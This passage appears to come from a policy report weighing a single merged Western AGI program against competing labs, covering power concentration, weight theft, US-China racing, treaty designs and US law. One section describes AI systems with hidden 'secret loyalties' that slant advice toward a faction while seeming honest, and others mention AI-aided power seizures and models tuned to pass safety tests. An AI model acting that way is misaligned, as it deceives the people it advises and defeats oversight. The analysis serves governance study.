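The audit team would look for ways the safety methods could fail, while a separate risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at every checkpoint. The Reactor Safety Study, sponsored by the Atomic Energy Commission, made such estimates for nuclear plants and put the danger very low. Reviewers later concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. Estimates for AI would rest on much weaker evidence, and a low number could do harm by reassuring the board. Naval Reactors' practice of inspecting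 ships and testing their crews regularly is a better model for the audit team.

Neither history is a good test of the geopolitics division, because the Atomic Energy Commission and Naval Reactors both left dealings with the Soviet Union mainly to others. News that a rival was catching up would also reach the people deciding whether to pause, so the safety board might do better without it.

The Commission's record is encouraging for the verification project. Its laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia built detectors for the Vela satellites, which began watching for secret nuclear explosions in October 1963, days after a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere and in space took effect. The AI study suggests Sandia as a possible home for the new verification work, which it would keep outside the secret core of the project to make cooperation with other countries easier. Naval Reactors would be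 a poor model for this work because it guards its designs closely.

The automated research plan has no real precedent, because nuclear reactors don't design new reactors. Under the proposal, the board would limit what AI systems could do in the laboratory, and oversight would increase as the systems sped up the research. Rickover preferred well-trained crews to automatic controls where possible. An AI program following his example would keep people in charge of each important experiment and accept slower progress. Its managers would find this hard if the government had told them to beat China.

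## Concentrated power, stolen secrets and the reaction of other states

A board or a congressional committee can stop a training run only if the people running the program obey. If a consolidated program succeeded, its leaders might be powerful enough to stop obeying. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson give this risk as their main reason against a merger. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could manage the arrival of advanced AI.

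Hadshar and Davidson compare several Western (in practice, American) programs with a single one. They expect a merger to reduce racing between Western companies and to concentrate power, though they can't say by how much. They don't know whether it would make the theft of model weights more or less likely, or whether it would ease the race with China. Their best guess, which they hold loosely, is that a merger would do more harm than good. They are much surer that nobody should feel confident a merger would be good.

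### From monopoly to seizure of power

Companies that test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, could also find and publicise signs of an attempt to seize power. After a merger, no domestic rival would benefit from exposing such an attempt.

Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, because customers can go elsewhere. A single program could keep its strongest system for its own use and sell older ones at a high price. Once AI can do most intellectual work, this would put newspapers, courts, opposition parties, other businesses and anyone else without the best system at a serious disadvantage in a dispute with the program.

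The program would probably also grow closer to the president. It would have all the White House attention that five companies have to share. It could draw on the government's money, intelligence and legal powers, and the president could use its AI. The program and the presidency would then depend on each other, when they might otherwise have resisted each other.

These changes could make it easier to seize power illegally, which has always required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A group whose AI could plan operations, watch opponents and pilot weapons would need far fewer people, and the AI would refuse only if its training had made it refuse.

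The group might not have to give open orders. Hadshar and Davidson worry about "secret loyalties", hidden biases in an AI system towards the interests of its developers or a small faction. Such a system could give thousands of officials honest advice on most subjects but slant it when the faction's interests were at stake. A few people with access to the training process might be able to build in a secret loyalty. Finding it would take independent experts with access to the model, and a merger would leave fewer of them.

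Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers the same superiority at home. This is a problem for people who want an American program to win so that it can protect democracy. Aschenbrenner relied on the long record of civilian control over armies, but armies consist of people, who can refuse an illegal order. That record is therefore weak evidence that civilians could control a force made up largely of AI. The same point applies to a private company, whose chief executive faces fewer formal checks than a president does.

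### Whether legal limits would hold

Supporters of a merger can reply that Congress could limit the program's power from the start. Hadshar and Davidson discuss several ways to do this. Many companies could adapt the program's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could bar the program from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media. It could also require the program to disclose what its systems can do and how dangerous it thinks they are.

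Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. A monopoly that stopped selling its best model would lose much less than a company whose customers could switch to a rival, so public access would depend on a policy that officials could reverse. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that explains what would keep the program within its limits once it had enormous power. The limits would probably hold best in the early years, while the program still needed Congress to pay for its chips and electricity.

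Keeping the companies separate doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power. If one of them automated AI research first, its models might improve so quickly that no rival could catch up. Rising costs could also drive most of the companies out. By Hadshar and Davidson's reasoning, a market whose revenue is more than twice the cost of training AGI has room for at least two programs, but not necessarily for five. If only two or three companies remained, they could collude. Fierce competition might also give an executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a model's secret loyalty.

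Hadshar and Davidson propose outside oversight of a developer that gets far ahead, and a duty for it to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They also suggest making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would keep rivals fairly close, but each sale would create another copy that could be stolen.

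### What thieves could reach

More programs mean more ways to steal model weights. Each company has its own networks, software and security team, and a mistake in any of them can let a thief in. Merging three companies would leave one set of defences to check instead of three.

Other risks grow with the total number of staff and sites, however many programs there are. Spies can bribe or blackmail any employee, and every building needs guards. Suppose three companies each have 100 people who could leak the weights, and a government in a hurry merges them into one program with 1,000 such people. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking each year, the annual chance of at least one leak rises from 26 percent to 63 percent. The program could avoid much of this increase by giving only a few people access to the weights, but that would slow down everyone who needed to work with them.

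Some critics of Hadshar and Davidson reply that several companies are only as secure as the weakest of them. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 50 percent chance of stealing a single program's model weights. If it splits its effort among three companies and its chance at each falls to one in three, it still has a 70 percent chance of stealing from at least one, since 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70. Each company would have to hold that chance to about 21 percent for the three together to be as safe as the single program. This calculation assumes that thefts are independent and that all three models are equally worth stealing, though the weights of a company a year behind would matter less.

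A merged program would probably get the government's best protection, including staff vetting, isolated networks and help from counterintelligence. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies equally well, or require them to protect themselves. In a discussion of the paper, Hadshar guessed that the government could secure between two and five projects to a very high standard, which might cover all five American frontier developers. Both admit that they are not security experts, and that auditors might struggle to check whether companies met the standard.

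Governments have failed to protect secrets before. The Manhattan Project worked in secret under military guard, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed its bomb designs to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the one used against Nagasaki. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency. Within weeks of the most damaging release, attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, a computer worm that disrupted British hospitals.

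A merger might also provoke more determined attacks. If Washington put all its AI researchers into one program, foreign governments would conclude that the technology was worth a great effort to obtain, and they might start before the new defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger would do more to protect model weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. Katzke and Futerman warn that intense surveillance could put off talented researchers, and that a program concentrated for security would be easier to destroy in a single military strike.

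### How much of a lead, and what to do with it

The security of the weights matters partly because theft could shorten American developers' lead over Chinese ones. A country that is a year ahead, unlike one that is a month ahead, can pause for several months to fix a safety problem and still finish first. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that speeding up American development now could reduce racing later, because a longer lead would leave more time to slow down when AI became most dangerous.

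A merger could lengthen the American lead by pooling computing power, but only if China didn't respond. Suppose American developers are 24 months from AGI and Chinese developers are 30. The table shows how the lead changes if either country's remaining work goes 25 percent faster.

| What the merger changes | American finish (months) | Chinese finish (months) | American lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
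| Nothing | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Only the United States speeds up | 19.2 | 30 | 10.8 |
| Both countries speed up | 19.2 | 24 | 4.8 |
| Only China speeds up | 24 | 24 | 0 |

If both go 25 percent faster, the American lead shrinks, because the same percentage saves more time for the country with more work left. China would need to speed up by only about 19 percent to bring the lead back to six months. The outcome in the last row could happen if bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas cancelled the benefit of pooling while China still reacted to the merger. Some critics would welcome a slow American program because it would leave more time for safety research, but it would do so only if other countries were slow too.

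Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond by merging its own developers and moving faster. It might also try to slow the American program down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The historical evidence on such reactions is mixed, since the Soviet Union responded much faster to a demonstrated American weapon than to an announced American plan. Stalin had known of the American bomb project for years through his spies, but he put his own program under a powerful new committee only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union took more than three years to respond to Apollo. China might react sooner than that because its AI developers seem to be only a few months behind.

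A government with a long lead also has to be willing to use it for safety. If Congress had created the program to beat China, a president who paused it would be accused of throwing the lead away. Rendall and colleagues make a similar objection to Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the lead for safety. They point out that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

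### How firm the verdict is

Hadshar and Davidson conclude against a merger after comparing two risks. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent and think a merger would barely reduce it, because China would speed up and because regulation could restrain the companies if they stayed separate. They also think a merger would make concentration of power more likely, and that this would be very harmful.

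An invented example shows why the first of those estimates matters. Suppose that with separate companies, the risk of losing control of AI is 10 percent and the risk that someone uses it to seize power is 2 percent. A merger lowers the risk of losing control to 8 percent but raises the risk of a power seizure to 6. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the merger is a mistake, because the total risk rises from 12 percent to 14. Now suppose the risk of losing control starts at 50 percent and a merger cuts it by the same proportion, to 40, while the power-seizure figures stay the same. The total then falls from 52 percent to 46, and the merger is worthwhile. People who think the risk of losing control is higher than Hadshar and Davidson do can therefore accept most of their analysis and still reject their conclusion.

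They say they could also be wrong if regulation of competing companies fails, if several companies are impossible to secure, or if China lacks the chips to speed up. They also reject the claim that a merger is inevitable, because the government could be closely involved in AI through contracts and partnerships, as it is in defence, and because antitrust law works against a monopoly. They think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of programs.

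### The race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue against a national program by accepting, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs that usually motivate it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act to survive. If both are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous.

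If superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, China and Russia would have to regard an American program as a threat to their existence. They could steal its work, which would end the United States' lead, or attack its data centres and chip factories before it finished. Better security would make theft harder, but that would make an attack more tempting. The United States could try to hide the program, but the construction and power use would probably reveal it. China might not attack if it expected to win the race, but the race would then be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without falling behind.

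Their other two dangers would remain even if the United States avoided a war. A system can gain a decisive advantage only by improving very fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it. If the Americans did keep control, a few of them would hold overwhelming power over the rest.

The argument depends partly on a belief about AGI's military power that the political scientist James Fearon doubts. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike or stop every missile fired in return. Its owner could never test such a plan in real conditions, and the other side could use decoys or new ways of delivering its weapons. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to race or to attack. Karl Mueller answers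 in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, so a false fear of losing their deterrent could still lead them to strike.

Rendall and colleagues think a preventive attack is unlikely for now. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a program, and neither Washington nor Beijing would lightly strike a nuclear power. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders would take the danger more seriously if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A merger could alarm other governments even if it didn't make the AI any stronger, because they would take it as a sign that Washington expected superintelligence soon.

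### How much trust an agreement needs

People who think a race is unavoidable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman propose a trust dilemma instead. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives those last two numbers the other way round, but their argument requires this version.)

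Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The country should therefore hold back if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence.

The answer changes sharply if a government fears being left behind more than it fears the race. If racing alone is worth 9 and holding back alone is worth -20, a country should hold back only if it is at least 95 percent sure that its rival will too. Both countries would still prefer mutual restraint, but they would need excellent inspections to achieve it. Katzke and Futerman's optimism therefore depends on governments believing that even the winner of a race would probably suffer a disaster.

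It also depends on whether inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman expect it to need huge data centres that satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. They borrow this test from the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who are less hopeful about AI. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI's military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable.

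The modest computing power behind Anthropic's recent models supports the pessimists' view of satellite monitoring. If better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a frontier model needs, satellites will be less able to identify the projects that matter, and inspectors will have to enter the facilities.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China were discussing AI while still competing over it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Four days later at the White House, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The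 Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But both governments then announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese statement still uses the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

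Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Afterwards, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work.

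The competition continued that week. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. This is a small example of the reaction Hadshar and Davidson fear, in which American pressure encourages China to build up its own industry.

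The two governments therefore seem willing to negotiate on accidents and military command but not on who leads. Nothing they have announced limits how fast either country develops AI. They may not have the nine years that Washington and Moscow took between setting up their hotline in 1963 and signing their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles in 1972. The Soviet arsenal more than doubled in that time.

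China's position is hard to read. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that it is racing to superintelligence, and cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of such a race comes almost entirely from the American side. Xi's calls for restraint fit that view, but a country that was behind might also make them to slow down the country in the lead, so they are weak evidence of what China would do if it caught up.

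The American and Chinese governments can still share safety methods while they compete, because neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing started their AI dialogue without merging any laboratories, so such exchanges don't require a merger. A single program in each country might make inspections simpler later. But if Washington presented a merger as a way to beat China, Beijing would have a reason to doubt its other assurances. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

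## Arrangements between full competition and a single program

The United States and China could agree to report AI accidents to each other without merging their AI programs. Companies within one country can share part of their work and compete on the rest.

| Arrangement | What developers share | What stays separate | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint safety research | Safety findings and tests | Models, products and pace | The member companies |
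| Shared training program | The costliest training runs | Adapting and selling the models | The program for training, each company for its products |
| Careful public program | Little, unless it publishes its results | All private development | The government, for its own program only |
| Competition, then merger | Little at first, later everything | Teams, until the merger | A government buyer, or the companies |
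| Multinational project | Money, chips and frontier training | Most products | Member governments, above all the United States |
| Open investment | Ownership and profits | Management, if there are several companies | Shareholders, within the host government's rules |
| Plan A | Nearly all research | Companies, data centres and products | The US and Chinese governments |

### Joint safety research and antitrust law

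Joint safety research is the arrangement that would change the least. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities. A larger version might resemble Sematech, with a joint laboratory, staff lent by the members and no work on products.

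American law allows competitors to do research jointly. Under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production and standard-setting, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who later sues them successfully over the notified work can recover only actual losses, instead of the triple damages normal in antitrust cases. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object.

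The law gives much less protection to an agreement on speed. If five companies agreed not to train stronger models for a year, they would be restricting what they sell, and a safety motive might not be a legal defence. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected that defence and said that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful must take the argument to Congress. The speed limits that Amodei wants would therefore be legally safest if Congress authorised them or the government imposed them.

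Companies can also use joint research to do less. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. AI companies might likewise find it convenient if none of them were first to adopt an expensive safeguard. If one of them found a safety method that also made its models more capable, it would have a strong reason not to share it.

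### One shared training program

In a shared training program, a single body would carry out the country's largest training runs and test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. It would do nothing else, and a legal ban on selling products or lobbying would keep it from turning its monopoly into wider power. Five or more companies would adapt the models for customers, build products around them and sell access. They would compete on price and usefulness, but no domestic company would race to train a stronger base model.

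Part of the chip industry already works this way. TSMC makes chips that Nvidia, AMD and Apple design, and sells none of its own design. Its customers trust it with their plans partly because it would lose their business if it began competing with them. A training program with a legal monopoly could not lose its customers, so keeping it from competing with them would depend on the law and on inspectors.

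The weak point is the boundary between training a model and adapting it. Developers now use a great deal of computing power for reinforcement learning after the initial training, which can add new abilities. Letting the companies do unlimited reinforcement learning would let them resume the race at that stage, while reserving it for the program would let the program decide what every product can do. A cap on the computing power used for adaptation would help, but officials would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

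The program would also need AI agents for its own research, so it would hold the country's strongest systems even if it never sold any. Every product would also inherit any flaw in the base model. Five companies might discover a flaw sooner than one company would, because they would use the model in different ways, but none would have another base model to switch to.

### A careful public program

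A government could instead leave the companies alone and start its own laboratory with orders to put safety first. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, such a laboratory can lead private firms to be more careful.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a pilot project that shows how a public program might begin. AI companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so governments would commit in advance to buying the next generation. They would then build a computing cluster and train a frontier model on it, with thorough risk assessments before, during and after training. The pilot would produce a working model and demonstrate standards that others could copy. Belfield wants it to work with the companies rather than compete with them.

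A public program is one more place where an accident could start. If five companies each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk is 22.6 percent. Adding a public program with a 1 percent chance raises it to 23.4 percent. The program would offset this increase if its example led each company to reduce its own risk even slightly, from 5 percent to 4.8 percent.

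The laboratory must stay near the frontier to have that influence. Researchers at a laboratory two years behind could not test their safety methods on the most capable systems, and companies could dismiss its standards as unsuited to their models. Staying close would cost far more than the Genesis Mission, and politicians who had approved that much spending might order the laboratory to get ahead of the companies.

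### Competing first and merging later

A government could also use down-selection for AI. Suppose it has 100 units of money for building a controllable AGI. It could give four teams 5 units each, keep the best two and give each of them 15, and spend the last 50 on one winner. This would let it try four methods and still keep half its budget for the most expensive stage.

The government would still lack a reliable test of AI safety methods, and teams that feared closure would tune their models to whatever test it used. Teams might be more open about their failures if the staff of a losing team were guaranteed jobs on the winning one, where their knowledge would still be useful.

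In its 2018 charter, OpenAI voluntarily committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project came close to building AGI first. The company worried that the last stage before AGI might become a race with too little time for safety. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

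This promise is unusual for a company, and it addresses the right problem. If several leading laboratories made it and believed each other, the laboratory in second place would have less reason to cut corners near the end. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to success, and rivals keep much of their progress secret. Two rivals could also each have a better-than-even chance of success, and OpenAI did not specify which one it would help.

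The promise has also become harder to keep because OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory in 2018, now has investors who are unlikely to want it to work for Anthropic or Google. A firmer version would name an outside panel to judge when the condition had been met and set in advance what the assisting company's shareholders would receive.

### Two multinational plans

Belfield's pilot is the first step in a planned partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. If the pilot succeeded, the partners would invest more in each generation of chips and later absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects. In the final phase, they would make agreements with adversaries. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more formal organisation, modelled on Intelsat, which countries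 founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together.

| | Belfield's partnership | MacAskill's project |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and allies, including Taiwan, with leading companies | Nine founding countries, without Taiwan; others may invest |
| Ordinary decisions | The US government, after consulting the others | Simple majority, with the United States holding 52% of votes |
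| Major decisions | The same | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| Other frontier projects | Continue at first, then join | Members ban them |
| Data centres | In the United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Protection against the United States | Allies can object or leave | Kill switches, and model weights split among the founders |

Belfield doubts Washington would let other governments outvote it. He compares his partnership to the F-35 program, in which allies share the costs in return for access and contracts, and he admits the program is notorious for overruns. The allies would still have some influence because the United States needs equipment they make, such as Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips.

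That influence is greatest before the project succeeds. Once the United States had an AGI running in its own data centres, an ally would gain much less leverage by threatening to leave or to withhold next year's chips. MacAskill designed his safeguards for that situation. No country could use the complete model weights unless six of the nine founders agreed to unlock them, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

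The switches bring back the unilateralist's curse. If each of nine governments could use them alone, and each had a 2 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 17 percent a year. That risk might be tolerable for a research program, but less so for one that hospitals depended on. Requiring two or three governments to act together would greatly reduce the risk and still allow them to stop an American seizure.

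MacAskill's voting rules restrain the United States less than they seem to. The other members would hold at most 48 percent of the votes, so they could never pass anything against it. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release it, require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States would need support. But 23 percent of the shares are open to outside investors, and shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent, the United States would own 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent. Unless the treaty fixed its votes at 52 percent, it could then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the six-founder rule would still restrain it.

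MacAskill tentatively favours such a project over an American one or regulated private companies, though he worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. Belfield ranks an allied partnership first on legitimacy, safety and peacefulness but last on feasibility. Belfield's case depends on frontier training becoming too expensive for most companies, and he concedes that better algorithms would weaken it. Kaplan's account of how little computing power recent Claude models needed is evidence that they have begun to do so.

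*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that countries other than the United States and China form their own partnership, with Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. This would add a competitor to the world race. The partnership would also start far behind, because the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. MacAskill thinks the threat of an "Airbus for AGI" could persuade the US government to negotiate.

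### One open company or several

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests sharing ownership instead of management. People and governments around the world would buy shares in one or more AGI companies, and the host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks rivals such as China would be less hostile to a company they partly owned, and would have less reason to race against it. One country might be allowed to own up to 20 percent.

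In the version with a single company, the government could subsidise that company, keep advanced chips from its competitors and let it buy those competitors without antitrust enforcement. The version with several companies is close to the present arrangement. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two. He notes that if one of several companies refused to build a harmful product, a competitor might sell it instead, and he counts this as an argument for having one company or very few.

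A company can be widely owned but controlled by a few people if some shares carry more votes than others. Bostrom gives an example in which some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If founders held 1 percent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to distribute both votes and profits widely, but founders who want to keep control have little reason to agree.

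The model would be most likely to fail when AGI looked close. A government can easily keep a promise not to nationalise the company while it is one of many, but the promise becomes much harder to keep once the company holds a decisive weapon. Bostrom would make seizure harder by placing data centres in several countries and giving powerful people shares they would want to protect. The US government might not let foreign governments buy shares at all, since the president can already block foreign investments that threaten national security.

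### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends having many more developers than there are now and limiting all of them. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

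Under the deal, both governments would first control the supply of new chips and track down the old ones, then move them to data centres that each side could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, gives the group's estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A secret project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to become decisive. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train models, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI systems roughly matched the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on alignment.

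The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes campuses where several companies keep their own data centres side by side, while American and Chinese monitors log what each one does. Outsiders could buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models. Nearly all research would also be public, so companies would gain little by racing to find better algorithms, as in Gan's model.

Model weights would remain secret. To stop anyone from copying them, the plan limits all data leaving a campus to about one megabyte a second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, could leave in only 12 days at that speed. But everything sent out would go into a public record, so a thief would have to disguise the weights. If the disguised weights could make up only a thousandth of the traffic, the theft would take about 32 years.

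Full publication would make algorithms much less secure. The AI Futures Project roughly estimates that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with about one-seventh if researchers lived and worked behind a sealed boundary. It accepts this because it fears badly designed regulation more than secret projects, and thinks outside experts would catch mistakes that officials missed. It would also slow algorithmic progress directly, because better algorithms make chips hidden in secret projects more dangerous.

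*Total research transparency would be nice* acknowledges that publication would reveal the leading companies' most valuable secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China. Its author, who works at the evaluation group METR, expects the world to settle for outside audits. A Semafor columnist thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. The agreements that Trump and Xi announced in the autumn fall far short of the plan.

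*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more damaging objection about what would happen after the governments signed. The plan explains in detail how they would see every use of computing power, but hardly explains how they would decide which uses to allow. If Washington thought a new model was safe and Beijing did not, either could threaten to destroy the other's data centres, though it would lose its own, but they would have no agreed way to settle the dispute. Such treaties also tend to end early. In 2023, Russia suspended its part in the last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and the treaty expired in 2026.

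### When to merge

Competing programs can merge later, but a government that merges them early may not be able to separate them again. This makes waiting valuable if the government will learn something by doing so. Suppose officials think a merger is equally likely to lower the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points or to raise it by 4, and expect to find out which within a year. Merging now would leave the expected risk unchanged. Waiting a year and merging only if that would help would lower it by 2 points. The wait is worthwhile if another year of competition adds less than 2 points of risk, but in Gan's main scenario it would add far more.

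Once a team is gone, it can be hard to replace. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, in 1989. About a decade later it needed more, but most of the people who had made it were gone and had left few records. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was faulty. They found that the material depended on an impurity that the old process had left in. The original workers had not known this. An AI laboratory could archive its code and model weights, but not its researchers' unwritten judgement about which experiments are worth trying.

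Some mergers are easier to undo than others. The US government took over the country's railways in December 1917 and gave them back in March 1920. Their owners could resume control because the companies' tracks and trains and most of their workers had stayed in place, and Congress had set a time limit on federal control. A government that wanted to be able to undo a merger of AI laboratories could put them under one management but leave their teams and data centres where they were. Moving everybody to one secure site would be much harder to reverse.

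The clearest sign that a merger had become urgent would be AI systems doing most AI research, because a laboratory might then pull ahead before regulators could react. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes defining such thresholds in advance and, once they are crossed, giving companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, which is a milder step than merging them. A merger would be easier to justify if the government had already tried a common rule and inspectors kept catching companies breaking it.

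Officials should also look at how similar the laboratories have become. If outside tests showed that all of them relied on the same safety method, merging them would give up little protection against that method failing, although the government could instead pay one laboratory to try a different method. If one laboratory's method clearly worked better than the others, a merger could spread it quickly. Repeated theft from several well-guarded companies would be another reason to merge, provided the government could show that a single site would be more secure.

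News of a Chinese breakthrough is the most likely trigger for consolidation, but it is one of the worst reasons to consolidate, because the new program would begin under orders to catch up.

### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act gives the president considerable power over AI companies, but it does not allow him to merge them. He can make them fill government orders first, which Belfield considers the act's main relevance here. The rules for these orders generally let a company refuse one for something it doesn't supply. The government could therefore get computing power ahead of other customers, but would have difficulty ordering Anthropic to train a model for a rival. The act also cannot stop researchers from resigning.

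The president's power to allocate scarce materials may matter more. If he could show that advanced chips were scarce and essential to national defence, he might direct most of them to one program. The other companies would keep their owners and staff but could no longer train frontier models. They would sue, and presidents have rarely used this power since the early Cold War, so nobody knows how far courts would let a president go.

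Another part of the act could support cooperation without a merger. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency arranged one of these agreements in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of masks and medicines. A similar agreement might let AI companies share security warnings or even coordinate a pause, though a court would have to accept that a pause served national defence.

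The government would need a new law from Congress to seize the laboratories outright. The original act of 1950 included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Even with a new law, the Constitution would require fair payment for the property taken, so Ackerman's plan to pay the owners nothing would probably fail in court. Paying the market price would cost trillions.

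A voluntary merger avoids that bill but is still subject to antitrust law. The Justice Department could decline to challenge it, as Bostrom suggests, but state governments and injured competitors can bring their own cases. A merger meant to last would need a law that exempted it from antitrust rules and, ideally, set conditions for undoing it.

### A shared program and a public one compared

The shared training program and the careful public program are useful to compare because an American government could try either without China's agreement. Imagine a country with five equal companies. Each has 20 units of computing power and uses 10 to serve customers, 9 to make its models more capable and 1 for safety research. The companies learn nothing from each other, and their research speeds up in proportion to the staff and computing power they put into it.

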